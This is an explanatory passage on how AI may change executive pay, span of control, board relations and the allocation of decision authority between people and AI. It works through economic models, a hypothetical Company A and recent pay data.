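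The table applies the model's equations to an example from Ide and Talamàs, in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and each question takes half the expert's time. Pay of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

| Type of AI | Pay of someone who can solve nothing alone | Pay of someone who can solve everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous, solves 42.5% of problems | 0.27 | 2.00 |
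| Autonomous, solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advice only, solves 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advice only, solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Autonomous AI raises the top expert's pay by 27% because it provides cheap subordinates. Advice from the better AI lowers it by 22%, because people take their questions to the AI instead of the expert, who gains no subordinates. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a rule that limits AI to giving advice would make pay more equal but reduce output.

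Experts can earn less with a stronger AI than with a weaker one, even when the AI works under them. Someone who can solve 98% of problems earns 1.45 without AI, 1.93 with the weaker autonomous AI and 1.73 with the stronger one, because the stronger AI leaves fewer problems for the expert to solve. Someone who can solve exactly as many problems as the AI always earns less than without it; at 85%, that person's pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85. If AI could solve everything, even the most knowledgeable people would earn less than they would without it.

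The effect on an executive's pay therefore depends mainly on where difficult questions go. If AI agents draft Company A's supply contracts and bring the unusual ones to the division head, the model suggests higher pay for the division head. If plant managers ask the AI about unusual contracts instead of the division head, it suggests lower pay. Both could happen at once, and Ide and Talamàs expect most real cases to fall between their two extremes.

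The model leaves out how hard it is for an expert to know whether AI is right. Xu and colleagues add this by assuming that AI makes confident mistakes that only someone with the relevant knowledge can catch. In their model, as AI improves, each expert supports fewer workers at first and more later. Demand for senior people can therefore hold steady or rise for a while, and a company that removes managers too soon may have nobody left to handle the difficult cases.

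Neither model includes power over the board or responsibility for failure, so they apply only to the part of Company A's $16 million that pays for knowledge. Even for that part, they treat a decision as a problem with a right answer, and the plant closure is only partly that kind of problem.

### How far one manager can reach

Span of control is the number of people, or AI agents, one manager directs. Each of them takes up some of the manager's time. Farach models how AI reduces that time, but assumes that some consequential decisions still need a person. The share of the manager's time that each subordinate takes is

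c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI the company has, and γ measures how well AI reduces routine coordination. The floor, f, is the share that AI cannot remove. The manager can direct at most 1/c people, and this limit approaches 1/f as AI improves.

Suppose each subordinate takes 10% of a division head's time, so the head can manage at most 10 people. If the floor is 4%, that limit rises to 14 people when γK is 1, 19 when it is 4 and 22 when it is 9. The limit never goes above 25, however good the AI becomes. With no floor, the limit would be 100 when γK is 9.

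Farach imposed the floor as an assumption, and nobody has measured it. This matters for pay because the long-run forecast depends heavily on it. In the model, managers receive a fixed share of what their teams produce. If output grows with team size to the power of 0.6, and there are enough equally good workers to fill every team, the results are:

| Floor, f | Most people one manager can direct | Long-run rise in the manager's pay |
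|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5 | 14% |
| 4% | 25 | 73% |
| 2% | 50 | 163% |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

These increases go to managers whose teams grow. If Company A had 1,000 employees to supervise and the number each manager could handle rose from 10 to 25, it would need 40 managers instead of 100. Farach's results on pay are for a fixed group of managers, so they cannot show what happens to the other 60.

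The floor also affects pay differences between managers. If everyone has the same floor, AI may help the most skilled managers first, but the others eventually catch up and the pay gap closes. If one manager's floor is 4% and another's is 5%, they end up with limits of 25 and 20 people, and the first permanently earns about 14% more. The gap may also grow beyond its final size before shrinking. The September 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier claim that inequality among managers always rises faster when AI favors the skilled more strongly.

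Companies seem to become flatter when they adopt AI. Farach cites a study of more than 3,100 public US companies, which found that they cut layers of management after adopting it. We would expect this if managers could direct more people, but it is not evidence of a floor, because the number of people each manager directs would rise at first either way.

To estimate the floor, Company A could record the time division heads spend on decisions that are costly to reverse and that no cheap trial could settle. It should choose which decisions count before looking at team sizes, because otherwise it could label whatever time remains as judgment. It should count only time that grows with the number of subordinates. A monthly board meeting takes the same time whether a manager has 10 subordinates or 20, so it does not by itself create this kind of limit.

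### A chief executive with a private adviser

The models so far concern how useful an executive is. Ferreira and Li instead model how AI changes the relationship between a chief executive and the board. They predict that the chief executive will be paid less, even when AI makes the chief executive more capable.

In their model, the chief executive looks for deals and must judge whether each one is good. A chief executive who is unsure can ask the board for help, but asking signals weakness, and a tough board will then look for a replacement. Shareholders therefore do best with a somewhat friendly board. It sometimes keeps a chief executive it should replace, but it hears about problems in time to help.

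A private AI adviser gives the chief executive another option. ECGI, a corporate governance institute, published an article in which Ferreira gives the example of an acquisition. A chief executive who once needed the directors' experience to think through the risks can now get scenarios and comparisons from AI, and may involve the directors later or less. In the model, the chief executive will still ask the board for help only if

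π ≤ (1 − η − κ) × w / B

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The chance that the board is tough enough to dismiss a chief executive who asks for help |
| 1 − η | The chance that the board solves the problem |
| κ | The chance that AI solves a problem the chief executive cannot |
| w | The bonus for a successful deal |
| B | What keeping the job is worth to the chief executive, apart from pay |

As AI improves, κ rises and the right-hand side shrinks. Shareholders then have to choose a friendlier board to keep the chief executive talking to it. That makes the job safer, so a smaller bonus is enough to make the chief executive work hard. If c is the personal cost of that effort, the bonus is 2c/(1 + κ).

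The next table uses Ferreira and Li's illustrative values of 0.4 for η, 0.048 for B and 0.02 for c. A successful deal is worth 1.

| | No AI | AI solves 20% of the problems the chief executive cannot | AI also raises the chief executive's own skill by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Chance of a tough board | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Chance of dismissal | 25% | 14% | 8% |
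| Expected pay over two periods | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.042 |

The bonus falls by 17% in the middle column, but expected pay falls by only 7%, partly because the chief executive is more likely to stay and be paid in the second period. These percentages are unsuitable for forecasting because Ferreira and Li chose the numbers to draw charts, and real boards dismiss only about 3% of chief executives a year.

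Lower pay and greater entrenchment go together because job security is part of what the chief executive receives. When the risk of dismissal falls, so does the premium for bearing it. In the model, the lower pay exactly offsets the added security, so the chief executive is no better or worse off.

Shareholders may lose even though they pay less. In the middle column, they save 0.0053 on the bonus but lose 0.0074 because the company keeps weak chief executives more often. The pay cut is a sign of a friendlier board, not a tougher one. If AI mainly improves the chief executive's skill, shareholders gain overall, because better decisions outweigh the loss from a friendlier board.

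The harm comes from having the AI available, even if the chief executive rarely uses it in place of the board. Once shareholders choose a friendlier board, the chief executive goes back to asking the board for help, so a survey of how often chief executives consult AI could miss the effect.

Two assumptions matter a great deal: the board still gives better advice than AI, and severance pay is limited. If the board's advice were no better, the chief executive would have no reason to ask for it. Without a limit on severance, the company could pay weak chief executives enough to admit a problem and leave. It could then keep a fully independent board whenever replacing them was worth more to the company than the job was to them. American tax rules and shareholder advisers discourage very large payments, but a company with room to raise severance could do that instead of choosing friendlier directors.

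Pay could also rise before it falls. Suppose AI could find deals by itself, and the chief executive could secretly present them as the result of hard work. The company would have to offer a larger bonus to make real effort worthwhile. In the example without other AI, if AI found a deal 20% of the time, the bonus would rise by 25%, from 0.040 to 0.050. Once AI found deals often enough, the company would stop paying for the chief executive's effort, and the bonus would fall to the minimum.

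### When directors use AI too

AI could make directors better advisers, which would give the chief executive more reason to consult them. In the example, the board solves 60% of the problems that reach it, and AI lowers the chance of a tough board from 50% to 28%. If AI also raised the board's success rate to 80%, that chance would recover only to 42%, even though the board and the chief executive's AI would each have improved by 20 percentage points. The board would have to solve 92% of problems to bring the chance back to 50%.

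Ferreira thinks the board is unlikely to have such a large advantage because chief executives use AI every day and most independent directors work part-time. That is plausible, but a company could narrow the gap by giving directors their own analysts and AI tools.

AI that helps the board discover problems on its own makes no difference in the model. If the board discovers a chief executive's problem, the chief executive faces a tough board but also gets its help, just as if they had asked for it. Detection would help if the board could prove that the chief executive had hidden something and cut their pay for it. Ferreira and Li rule this out because they think the problems are too complicated to describe in a contract. Their argument is stronger for a vague strategic doubt than for a failed plant test that the chief executive left out of a memo.

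Chen and Han (2026) warn of a different risk when executives use AI. In their model, as Ferreira and Li summarize it, chief executives' interests differ from the company's, and more detailed and precise information gives them more room to make choices that suit themselves. For example, a chief executive who wants to run a bigger company could use AI to find the acquisition that is easiest to defend with numbers. Companies can reduce the damage by changing contracts, but this costs money, and adopting AI may lower profits.

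The two models call for different remedies. A friendlier board would help if the chief executive were hiding problems out of fear, but it could make things worse if the chief executive were pursuing a personal goal. To judge which is more likely, a board could look at what the chief executive brings to it. Problems reported late suggest fear, while polished proposals that would all make the company larger suggest bias.

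### Telling the models apart

| Model | Predicted change in executive pay | Observable fact that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bundle | Falls | Boards stop requiring analytical skill, and more candidates qualify |
| Strong bundle | May rise | Executives still work through the analysis themselves, and better ones add more value than before |
| Hierarchy with autonomous AI | Rises for the most knowledgeable | AI agents pass their unsolved problems to executives |
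| Hierarchy with advice-only AI | Can fall at the top and rises at the bottom | Managers take questions to AI that they used to take to executives |
| Limited reach | Rises, then levels off | Spans stop growing although AI keeps improving |
| Friendlier boards | Falls | Dismissals and board independence fall together with pay |

A researcher cannot tell which model is right from pay alone. Suppose Company A's next chief executive earns $15 million instead of $16 million. If the board had six suitable candidates instead of the usual two, the weak bundle is a good explanation. If the number of candidates did not change but the new directors are the chief executive's former colleagues, Ferreira and Li's model fits better. One appointment proves little, so the researcher would need to look for the same pattern at many companies.

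Ferreira and Li add that their prediction applies to the chief executive's own use of AI, with everything else held constant. If the whole company adopts AI and becomes more valuable, the chief executive's pay may rise too, even if the board has become friendlier. A good test would compare similar companies whose chief executives got access to AI at different times for an unrelated reason, such as a software supplier's delivery schedule.

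Several mechanisms can also operate at once and hide each other's effects on pay. Suppose $6 million of Company A's pay is for judgment, and better analysis makes that judgment 19% more valuable. If the chief executive captured the full increase, pay would rise by $1.1 million. If a friendlier board also cut the $16 million total by 7%, pay would fall by $1.1 million. The published total would not change, although the chief executive would be doing more valuable work and would be harder to dismiss.

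## Forecasting pay for three executive jobs

A forecaster can divide an executive's pay into parts, adjust each part separately and add up the results. On one set of assumptions, cheap analysis cuts the pay of Company A's chief executive by a tenth, its division heads by almost a third and its head of strategy by more than half. On other plausible assumptions, the chief executive gets a raise. The method is therefore most useful for finding which assumptions a forecast depends on.

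### The calculation

total pay = J + R + B

J pays for judgment and the analysis that goes with it. It also has to include relationships, effort and leadership, because no study has separated them from judgment. R is rent extraction, and B pays for the burdens of risk and responsibility. Cheap analysis changes J as follows:

new J = J × [(1 − a)g + ak]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The share of J that pays for analysis |
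| k | The fraction of its old price that analysis keeps |
| g | The new value of the remaining work, as a multiple of the old value |

Every input in the next table is an assumption. In all three jobs k is 0.1, so the price of analysis falls by 90%. R and B stay fixed. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Job | J | R | B | a | g | Pay now | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
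| Chief executive | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 16 | 14.4 | −10% |
| Head of strategy | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.54 | −55% |
| Division head | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.74 | −30% |

For the chief executive, $3.6 million of J pays for analysis and $5.4 million for everything else. The analysis portion falls to $0.36 million and the rest rises by 30% to $7.02 million, so J becomes $7.38 million. Adding the unchanged $7 million of R and B gives a total of about $14.4 million.

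Some of these assumptions are better supported than others. The chief executive's B of $4 million is the midpoint of the earlier range of $2.9–5.1 million. The R of $3 million is the $2 million that Company A pays above the benchmark for its size, plus $1 million of rent assumed to be in the benchmark itself. J is whatever remains.

The value of k, 0.1, comes from the acquisition memo. Including checking, the AI version cost about a fifth as much as the staff version and a fortieth as much as the consultants' version. Setting k to a fifth would put the chief executive's pay at $14.7 million, and setting it to a fortieth would put it at $14.1 million, so the choice of k hardly affects pay for this job.

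Nobody has measured g. It combines the two opposing effects described earlier: judgment becomes more useful, but more people qualify for the job. If the second effect were stronger, g could be below 1. If g were 0.8, the chief executive would earn $11.7 million.

### Which assumptions matter most

J rises only if the remaining work gains enough value to make up for the lost pay for analysis. The break-even point is

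g = (1 − ak) / (1 − a)

For pay to rise, g must exceed 1.6 for the chief executive, 1.9 for the division head and 4.6 for the head of strategy. A raise is therefore much more plausible for the chief executive than for the head of strategy. If g were 2, the chief executive's total pay would rise to $18.2 million.

The next table shows the chief executive's pay in millions of dollars for different values of a and g, with k still at 0.1.

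| Share of J that is analysis | g = 1.0 | g = 1.3 | g = 1.6 | g = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| a = 0.4 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| a = 0.6 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 14.7 |

When g is 1.3 and a is 0.25, pay does not change. The earlier audit's similar figure, a quarter of the chief executive's hours, measures time rather than pay, so it does not determine a.

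A board could estimate *a* more directly by imagining two candidates who are identical except that one needs other people to do all the analysis. If the board would offer that candidate $12.4 million instead of $16 million, it values the analysis at $3.6 million, which is 40% of *J*. Directors might disagree about the size of the discount, but the source of their disagreement would be clear.

Uncertainty about rent has a fairly small effect on this forecast. If R were zero and the $3 million belonged in J, the forecast would be $13.8 million, about $0.5 million lower. By comparison, moving a from 0.4 to 0.2 changes the forecast by $2.2 million. Rent matters more at higher values of g because it does not grow with the value of judgment.

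The forecast for the division head's pay assumes that the job stays the same size. If AI let one person run two divisions, the cube-root rule for company size would raise the forecast by 26%, to about $2.2 million. Even running two divisions, the division head would earn less than the current $2.5 million.

### When rent and risk move too

AI could reduce R by giving directors their own analysis of what the chief executive is worth. Weaker disclosure rules, like those the SEC proposed in November, could raise R because shareholders would find it harder to object to pay they cannot see.

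Bonuses for adopting AI are another possible source of rent, though a small one so far. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reports that 58 of about 2,500 public companies included AI in executive incentives in their 2026 filings. Only 12% of the 58 used an explicit AI measure, while 28% considered AI when they assessed an executive's individual performance, which makes generous awards easier. One industrial company gave AI adoption a weight of roughly 5% in its annual bonus. At Company A, that would be worth $125,000, which a chief executive could earn by installing AI tools even if nobody used them.

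B depends partly on the chance of dismissal. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* found that outsiders made up 33% of new chief executives in the S&P 500 in 2025, up from 18% in 2024. Boards that are more willing to hire outsiders may also be more willing to dismiss their current chief executive. Departures are rising, but they include retirements, so the rise does not necessarily mean a larger B. More outside hiring could also affect J, since companies that bid for each other's executives have to pay them closer to what they are worth elsewhere.

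Other changes in risk are unrelated to AI. Batish found that the median value of S&P 500 chief executives' perks rose 17.7% in 2025, to $310,369, largely because companies spent more on security after the murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. This spending is a poor measure of B because it reduces the danger instead of compensating executives for it.

R and B can move in opposite directions. The next table combines the chief executive's new J of $7.4 million with two invented boards. Peters and Wagner estimate that each percentage point of dismissal risk raises pay by about 7%, and the table applies that rate to the original $16 million.

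| Board | Yearly chance of dismissal | R | B | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 3% | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | $14.4 million |
| Tougher | 5% | $2.0 million | $6.3 million | $15.7 million |
| Friendlier | 1% | $4.0 million | $2.0 million | $13.4 million |

The tougher board pays more in total, even though it has cut the rent by a third. Someone who saw only total pay might conclude that the friendlier board bargained harder.

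### What happened to pay in 2025

Chief executives' pay is still rising, which looks like evidence against a 10% cut. The median rise in the S&P 500 was 5.9%, down from the 9.7% that Batish recorded a year earlier. AI may not explain the slowdown, since pay grew by only 0.9% in 2022, when AI could do far less.

Pay for other top jobs also rose, with one exception. Gioino (2026), in *Executive pay climbed again in 2025*, reports these medians from a single data firm:

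| Job | Companies | Median pay, 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | All in the data, without Musk | $4.75 million | +13% |
| Finance chief | All in the data | $1.94 million | +10.6% |
| Chief technology officer | Technology sector | $2.59 million | +10% |
| Chief information officer | All in the data | $1.34 million | −7.3% |

Chief information officers usually run a company's internal systems, while chief technology officers often develop the products it sells. AI might have made the first job easier to fill and the second more valuable. However, few companies report what they pay a chief information officer, so the median reported pay for that job could fall just because different people appear in the data.

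Most companies had also barely started using AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyzes a US Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. More than half of those used it in three functions or fewer. Adoption was 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, so any effect on pay would probably appear there first. The 2025 figures are too early to confirm or refute the forecasts for Company A.

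### Who reaches the top-paid list

Companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, have to publish lists of their top-paid executives. Tonello, Hodgson and colleagues counted who appeared on those lists in *How the C-Suite Is Evolving*.

| Job | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business-unit heads | 1,734 | 1,475 | −15% |
| Legal chiefs and similar roles | 1,154 | 1,390 | +20% |
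| Chief operating officers | 849 | 901 | +6% |
| Chief technology officers | 155 | 249 | +61% |
| Human resources chiefs | 148 | 230 | +55% |

The 61% rise in technology chiefs amounts to 94 people. Legal roles grew by 236, while the number of business-unit heads, who do roughly the same job as Company A's division heads, fell by 259. The growth in legal roles is consistent with companies paying more for responsibility, but it could also reflect a greater need for legal expertise.

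The drop in business-unit heads on the list fits the forecast of lower pay for division heads, but it is weak support because the list reflects pay rank within a company. A division head who got a 5% raise would still drop off if the legal chief got 15% and overtook them. Tonello and colleagues attribute the decline to companies moving power from divisions to central departments, and their comparison starts in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. To test the forecast, a researcher would need to track division heads' pay whether or not they stayed on the list.

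### Layers of management

If AI reduces the need for managers, companies should have fewer layers between the chief executive and the most junior staff. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) inferred these layers from the online resumes of employees at more than 3,100 US public companies. If people often moved from one job to another but rarely back, it ranked the second job higher. It then grouped jobs of similar rank into layers.

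Companies that advertised more AI jobs later had fewer layers. The estimate implies that a company's layers would fall by about 3% if the AI share of its job postings rose by five percentage points. That is less than a third of one layer at a company with ten. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and Ewens and Giroud call their tests under-powered because the number of layers at a company changes little from year to year. In a revised version with more data, they put the average at six layers instead of ten, but still find that companies flatten after adopting AI. The direction of the change is therefore more credible than any count of layers.

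The number of management layers should change little even if AI lets each manager direct many more people. In Farach's model, the number of layers is log(N)/log(S), rounded up, where N is the number of workers and S is the number each manager can direct. A company with 10,000 workers and 10 per manager needs four layers. It would need only three if each manager could direct 22 people. Pay and jobs could change a good deal before a layer disappeared.

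Companies that invested more in earlier forms of AI also tended to become flatter. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied US public companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. Where the share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more, the junior share of staff rose by 1.6%, while middle management fell by 0.8% and senior roles by 0.7%. The studies of more recent AI described earlier found that junior employment fell, so a forecast that companies will need more junior staff, based on the older trend, now looks wrong.

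None of these results measures what AI does to executives' pay. Ewens and Giroud found that chief executives earn higher salaries and bonuses at companies with more layers, among companies of similar size in the same industry. Having nine layers instead of ten is associated with about 4% less, or $150,000 of the $4 million that Company A pays in salary and bonus. But companies with more layers may be harder to run, in which case removing one would not reduce the chief executive's pay.

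Pay could fall for the managers in between if their jobs became easier to do. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that after companies adopted software for coordinating work, they hired fewer managers per non-manager and listed fewer required skills in their job ads for managers. That resembles what happened to inventory clerks, although the study covers ordinary managers, not executives.

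### Paying people who manage software

Many companies base a manager's grade and pay partly on how many people the manager directs. In November 2026, Clark asked human resources chiefs and other specialists what should happen when AI agents replace those people (*Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, Clark 2026). The head of people at Altana, a supply-chain technology company with about 300 employees, said companies would have to rethink how they calculate pay. She suggested that if everyone directs agents, everyone is arguably a manager and should be paid like one.

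A simple pay scale shows the problem. Suppose Company A pays a manager $140,000 plus $3,000 for each of 20 subordinates, or $200,000 in total. The manager replaces ten subordinates with 30 AI agents, and the team produces as much as before.

| What the pay scale counts | Manager's pay |
|---|---|
| People only | $170,000 |
| People and agents equally | $260,000 |
| The team's output | $200,000 |

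If pay depends on counting only people, the manager loses $30,000 for making a change that saves Company A ten salaries, so managers would have good reason to avoid such changes. Counting agents is worse, because the manager could split 30 agents into 60 and collect another $90,000. Paying for output avoids both problems, but it gives the manager nothing for the savings, so the company might add a bonus for them.

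Managing agents takes effort. Brian Elliott, a former executive at Google and Slack, told Clark that he had learned to run no more than two or three at once. Agents also make mistakes without flagging them, so someone has to check their work. Even so, if many people can supervise three agents, employers will not have to pay much for it.

Everyone Clark spoke to agreed that companies could not cut the pay of current managers who replaced half their staff with agents, because those managers had saved so much money. These are opinions, not pay records, but they suggest that the $1.74 million forecast for the division head is more likely to apply to the next person in the job than to the current one.

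A few companies have promised to share the savings. Ellison (2026) reports in *ClickUp Cut 22% and Promised $1M Salary Bands* that ClickUp, a software company, cut about 290 of its 1,300 employees, deployed 3,000 agents and announced million-dollar salary bands for those who stayed. A salary band sets what someone could earn, so we can't tell from the announcement how many people will earn that much.

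### Could a stock-market boom hide the effect?

Boards often cite share prices when they raise pay. Goldman Sachs's board pointed to a 57% gain in the bank's shares when it awarded David Solomon almost $119 million (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Under Gabaix and Landier's equation, pay also rises in line with company values when all large companies grow together. A modest boom could therefore hide the chief executive's entire forecast pay cut. An 11% rise in the value of every large company would be enough if the whole package rose by the same percentage. If only J rose, it would take a 22% rise.

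AI may be causing part of that boom, which makes the effects harder to separate. Broadcom linked some of chief executive Hock Tan's shares to AI revenue targets, according to Fair Play Talks. An executive paid this way could earn more because customers are buying AI products, even if AI had made the executive's own analysis worthless.

One way around this is to compare jobs within the same company. A boom should raise pay for most of its executives, so it has less effect on the ratio between them. Company A's head of strategy now earns 7.5% as much as the chief executive. Under the forecasts, that would fall to 3.8%, while a division head's share would fall from 15.6% to 12.1%. If all these ratios held steady for several years while AI took over most of the analysis, the assumed differences between the jobs would probably be wrong.

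The comparison is less reliable if one executive receives far more shares than another, or if the company expands one executive's job. A researcher should use grant-day values and leave out executives whose responsibilities changed. In Gioino's data, finance chiefs' pay grew 2.4 percentage points more slowly than chief executives' pay in 2025, but one year isn't enough to show a trend.

### Why the parts do not simply add up

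The calculation's main weakness is that it treats J, R and B as separate amounts, when a change in one can change the others.

Risk is the clearest case, because an executive with lower pay has less to lose from dismissal. B is a quarter of the chief executive's $16 million. If B remained a quarter of the total after J fell, the forecast would be $13.8 million instead of $14.4 million. If R also shrank in proportion, the forecast would be $13.1 million.

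Lower pay also weakens the incentive to be careful. In the earlier example of pay as a bond, carelessness saved the chief executive effort worth $1 million. If Company A's pay fell to $11.1 million, the lowest figure in the sensitivity table, carelessness would cost the executive only about $0.8 million in expected pay. The board might then have to restore some of the cut, so the fall in J would lead to a rise in B.

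Adding the three parts makes a forecaster state each assumption, but boards don't necessarily set pay that way. The parts can also affect one another, and these effects can be as large as the differences the forecaster is arguing about.

### Signs of a bad forecast

- **The same percentage applies to every job.** Company A's three forecasts range from −10% to −55%, mainly because the jobs contain different amounts of analysis.
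- **The share of analysis comes from a list of tasks that AI can do.** The reasons why past candidates failed to get the job are better evidence.
- **The price of analysis leaves out checking.** If k included only the bill for using AI, the head of strategy's forecast would be $0.46 million. With checking at the level of the acquisition memo, it would be $0.61 million.
- **Someone changed g after seeing the answer.** It is the easiest number to adjust until the forecast looks reasonable, so forecasters should write down its range, and their reasons, before calculating anything.
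- **The cut takes effect immediately.** Most of it should come when the board hires a successor.
- **Any outcome would fit.** A useful forecast for Company A might be that by 2030 its head of strategy will earn less than 6% as much as the chief executive. If the figure is still 7.5%, the forecaster should lower a or raise g for that job.

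## Deciding who keeps the right to decide

The pay forecasts for Company A assume that its executives still make the decisions. If an AI system makes them, or an executive signs whatever the system recommends, the company is no longer paying for the executive's judgment. AI suits frequent decisions that the company can check and reverse, such as small price changes. Decisions like closing a plant should stay with a person who has the time and knowledge to reject the AI's recommendation. If the executive lacks either, the company is paying them to take the blame for a choice that other people made when they set up the system.

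### An executive who signs everything

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over it, and it belongs to whoever has the information needed to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but if the boss knows little about the options and some of them would be disastrous, choosing a different one is riskier than approving the subordinate's plan. The boss therefore approves it, provided that their interests do not differ too much.

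In their model, the company expects to gain this much from a decision, before the cost of the boss's time:

value = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

B is the value of the best plan, and E is the chance that the boss learns enough to pick it. The subordinate is well informed with probability e and recommends a personal favorite worth a fraction α of B.

Company A's chief executive has 240 hours a year for large investments, enough to spend 20 hours on each of 12 plans or 4 hours on each of 60. If 20 hours gives an 80% chance of understanding a plan well enough to improve on it, and 4 hours gives a 20% chance, the chief executive really decides about ten of the 12 plans, but only 12 of the 60, and signs the other 48 because the system recommended them.

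This may still be good for shareholders. If B is $10 million, e is 0.9 and α is 0.7, each plan is worth $9.3 million with 20 hours of attention and $7.0 million with 4 hours. Sixty hurried decisions are worth $422 million, compared with $111 million for 12 careful ones. Aghion and Tirole similarly find that, in a sense, the best-designed organizations always overload their bosses.

However, the model assumes that an informed subordinate's plan is never worse than doing nothing. If each of the 48 unexamined plans had a one-in-20 chance of losing $200 million, the expected loss would be $480 million, more than the whole gain from approving so many plans.

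The subordinates in the model might favor a project because it helps their careers. An AI system has no career, but people chose its goals and data, and some of the real authority passes to them when the chief executive signs without understanding.

### When AI has the final say, people may stop looking

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted this model to AI. The AI has a fixed chance, E, of finding the best plan for the company. A person can also investigate, but this takes effort, and the person prefers a somewhat different plan. The company gives one of them the final say, and the person then chooses how hard to work.

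If the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only when the AI finds nothing. This happens less often as the AI improves, so the person has less reason to investigate. A person with the final say also works less as the AI improves, because the AI's plan is a reasonable fallback, but the drop is smaller. The benefit of a little more effort is (1 − Eβ)b with the final say and (1 − E)b without it. E is the probability that the AI finds a plan, b is what the person gains from their favorite plan, and β is the fraction of that gain they would get from the company's best plan.

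The table applies the model to a division head at Company A. The best plan is worth $10 million to the company, and the division head's favorite is worth $9 million. The division head gets half as much personal benefit from the best plan as from the favorite. Without AI, the division head has an 80% chance of working out what the plans are worth, and the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort.

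| AI's chance of finding the best plan | Division head's chance of being informed, with the final say | Value to Company A | Division head's chance, if AI has the final say | Value to Company A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | $7.2 million | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 30% | 68% | $7.1 million | 56% | $6.5 million |
| 60% | 56% | $7.7 million | 32% | $7.2 million |
| 90% | 44% | $9.0 million | 8% | $9.1 million |

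When the AI has a 60% chance of finding the best plan, the division head should keep the final say, but only because the choice affects how hard the division head works. If the division head worked as hard as before under either arrangement, giving the AI the final say would be worth $8.9 million, and leaving it with the division head would be worth $8.4 million. An AI with a 30% chance is worse than no AI, because the division head relies on it too much. An AI with a chance of at least α, which is 90% here, should always have the final say. The 2020 paper's shortcut for comparing the two arrangements inverts the ratio of the two effort levels, so a company should compare the full payoffs instead.

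In Athey and colleagues' model, a company can rationally choose an AI that fails more often than necessary, or one biased toward plans employees dislike, to make them work harder. But employees who discovered this might stop trusting any of the system's recommendations.

In the basic model, the AI either finds the best plan or reports nothing, so it never makes a confident mistake. The division head also has no bonus to earn and no fear of dismissal. A real company could use bonuses or the threat of dismissal to keep the head alert while AI had the final say, but it would then have to pay for attention it got free when the head made the decision.

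### Who should check last

In *Optimal Integration*, Zhong (2025) reaches a conclusion more favorable to AI by looking at errors. A plan passes through several reviewers, and each can correct errors but may also introduce new ones. Zhong rates reviewers by their ability to correct errors relative to the new errors they make. The highest-rated reviewer should go last, because nobody will correct the last reviewer's mistakes.

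For example, 20 of Company A's 100 plans contain a serious error. The chief executive corrects 60% of the bad plans but spoils 5% of the sound ones, for a score of 12. The AI corrects 50% and spoils 1%, for a score of 50, so it should go last even though it corrects a smaller share of errors. If the AI spoiled 6% of the sound plans, its score would drop to about 8, and the chief executive should go last instead.

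| Sound plans that the AI spoils | Bad plans left if the AI goes last | Bad plans left if the chief executive goes last |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| 6% | 11.3 | 10.2 |

Zhong concludes that generative AI is more likely than earlier technology to be the best final decision-maker, and that using it this way saves human effort but risks hallucination, meaning false statements that the AI presents as fact. In the model, people also work less hard at early stages than at late ones, which fits Athey and colleagues' result. The practical difficulty is measuring the scores. Company A could estimate both error rates for pricing from thousands of price changes, but it will never close enough plants to estimate them for closures.

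A second opinion is also less useful when both reviewers make the same mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) found that the benefit of combining independent human and AI judgments seems to depend on their errors being unrelated. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), if the errors tend to coincide, the AI has to be more accurate, or the person less accurate, for the combination to help.

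People can also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which a weak AI can make a person's decisions worse if the two share some of their information. If they share most of it, the person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong. A chief executive who has read the same order book as the AI should not treat its agreement as confirmation, and would learn more by phoning the customer who might leave.

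### What company law protects

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a human being. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director. Its wording allows another company to be a director too, but not an AI system, because an AI system is not a legal person.

These rules ensure that somebody owes duties to the company and that shareholders can remove or sue that person, but they cannot ensure that the person understands what the company is doing. A director who approves 60 recommendations a year without understanding them has almost no real authority over those decisions, despite having full formal authority.

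Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, reports from officers and employees, and outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. But the law describes outside experts as persons, so it is unclear whether the protection would extend to a director who relied on an AI system's recommendation. A board would be safer relying on a finance chief who had checked the system's work. The protection covers directors, so a chief executive acting as an officer cannot assume that it applies.

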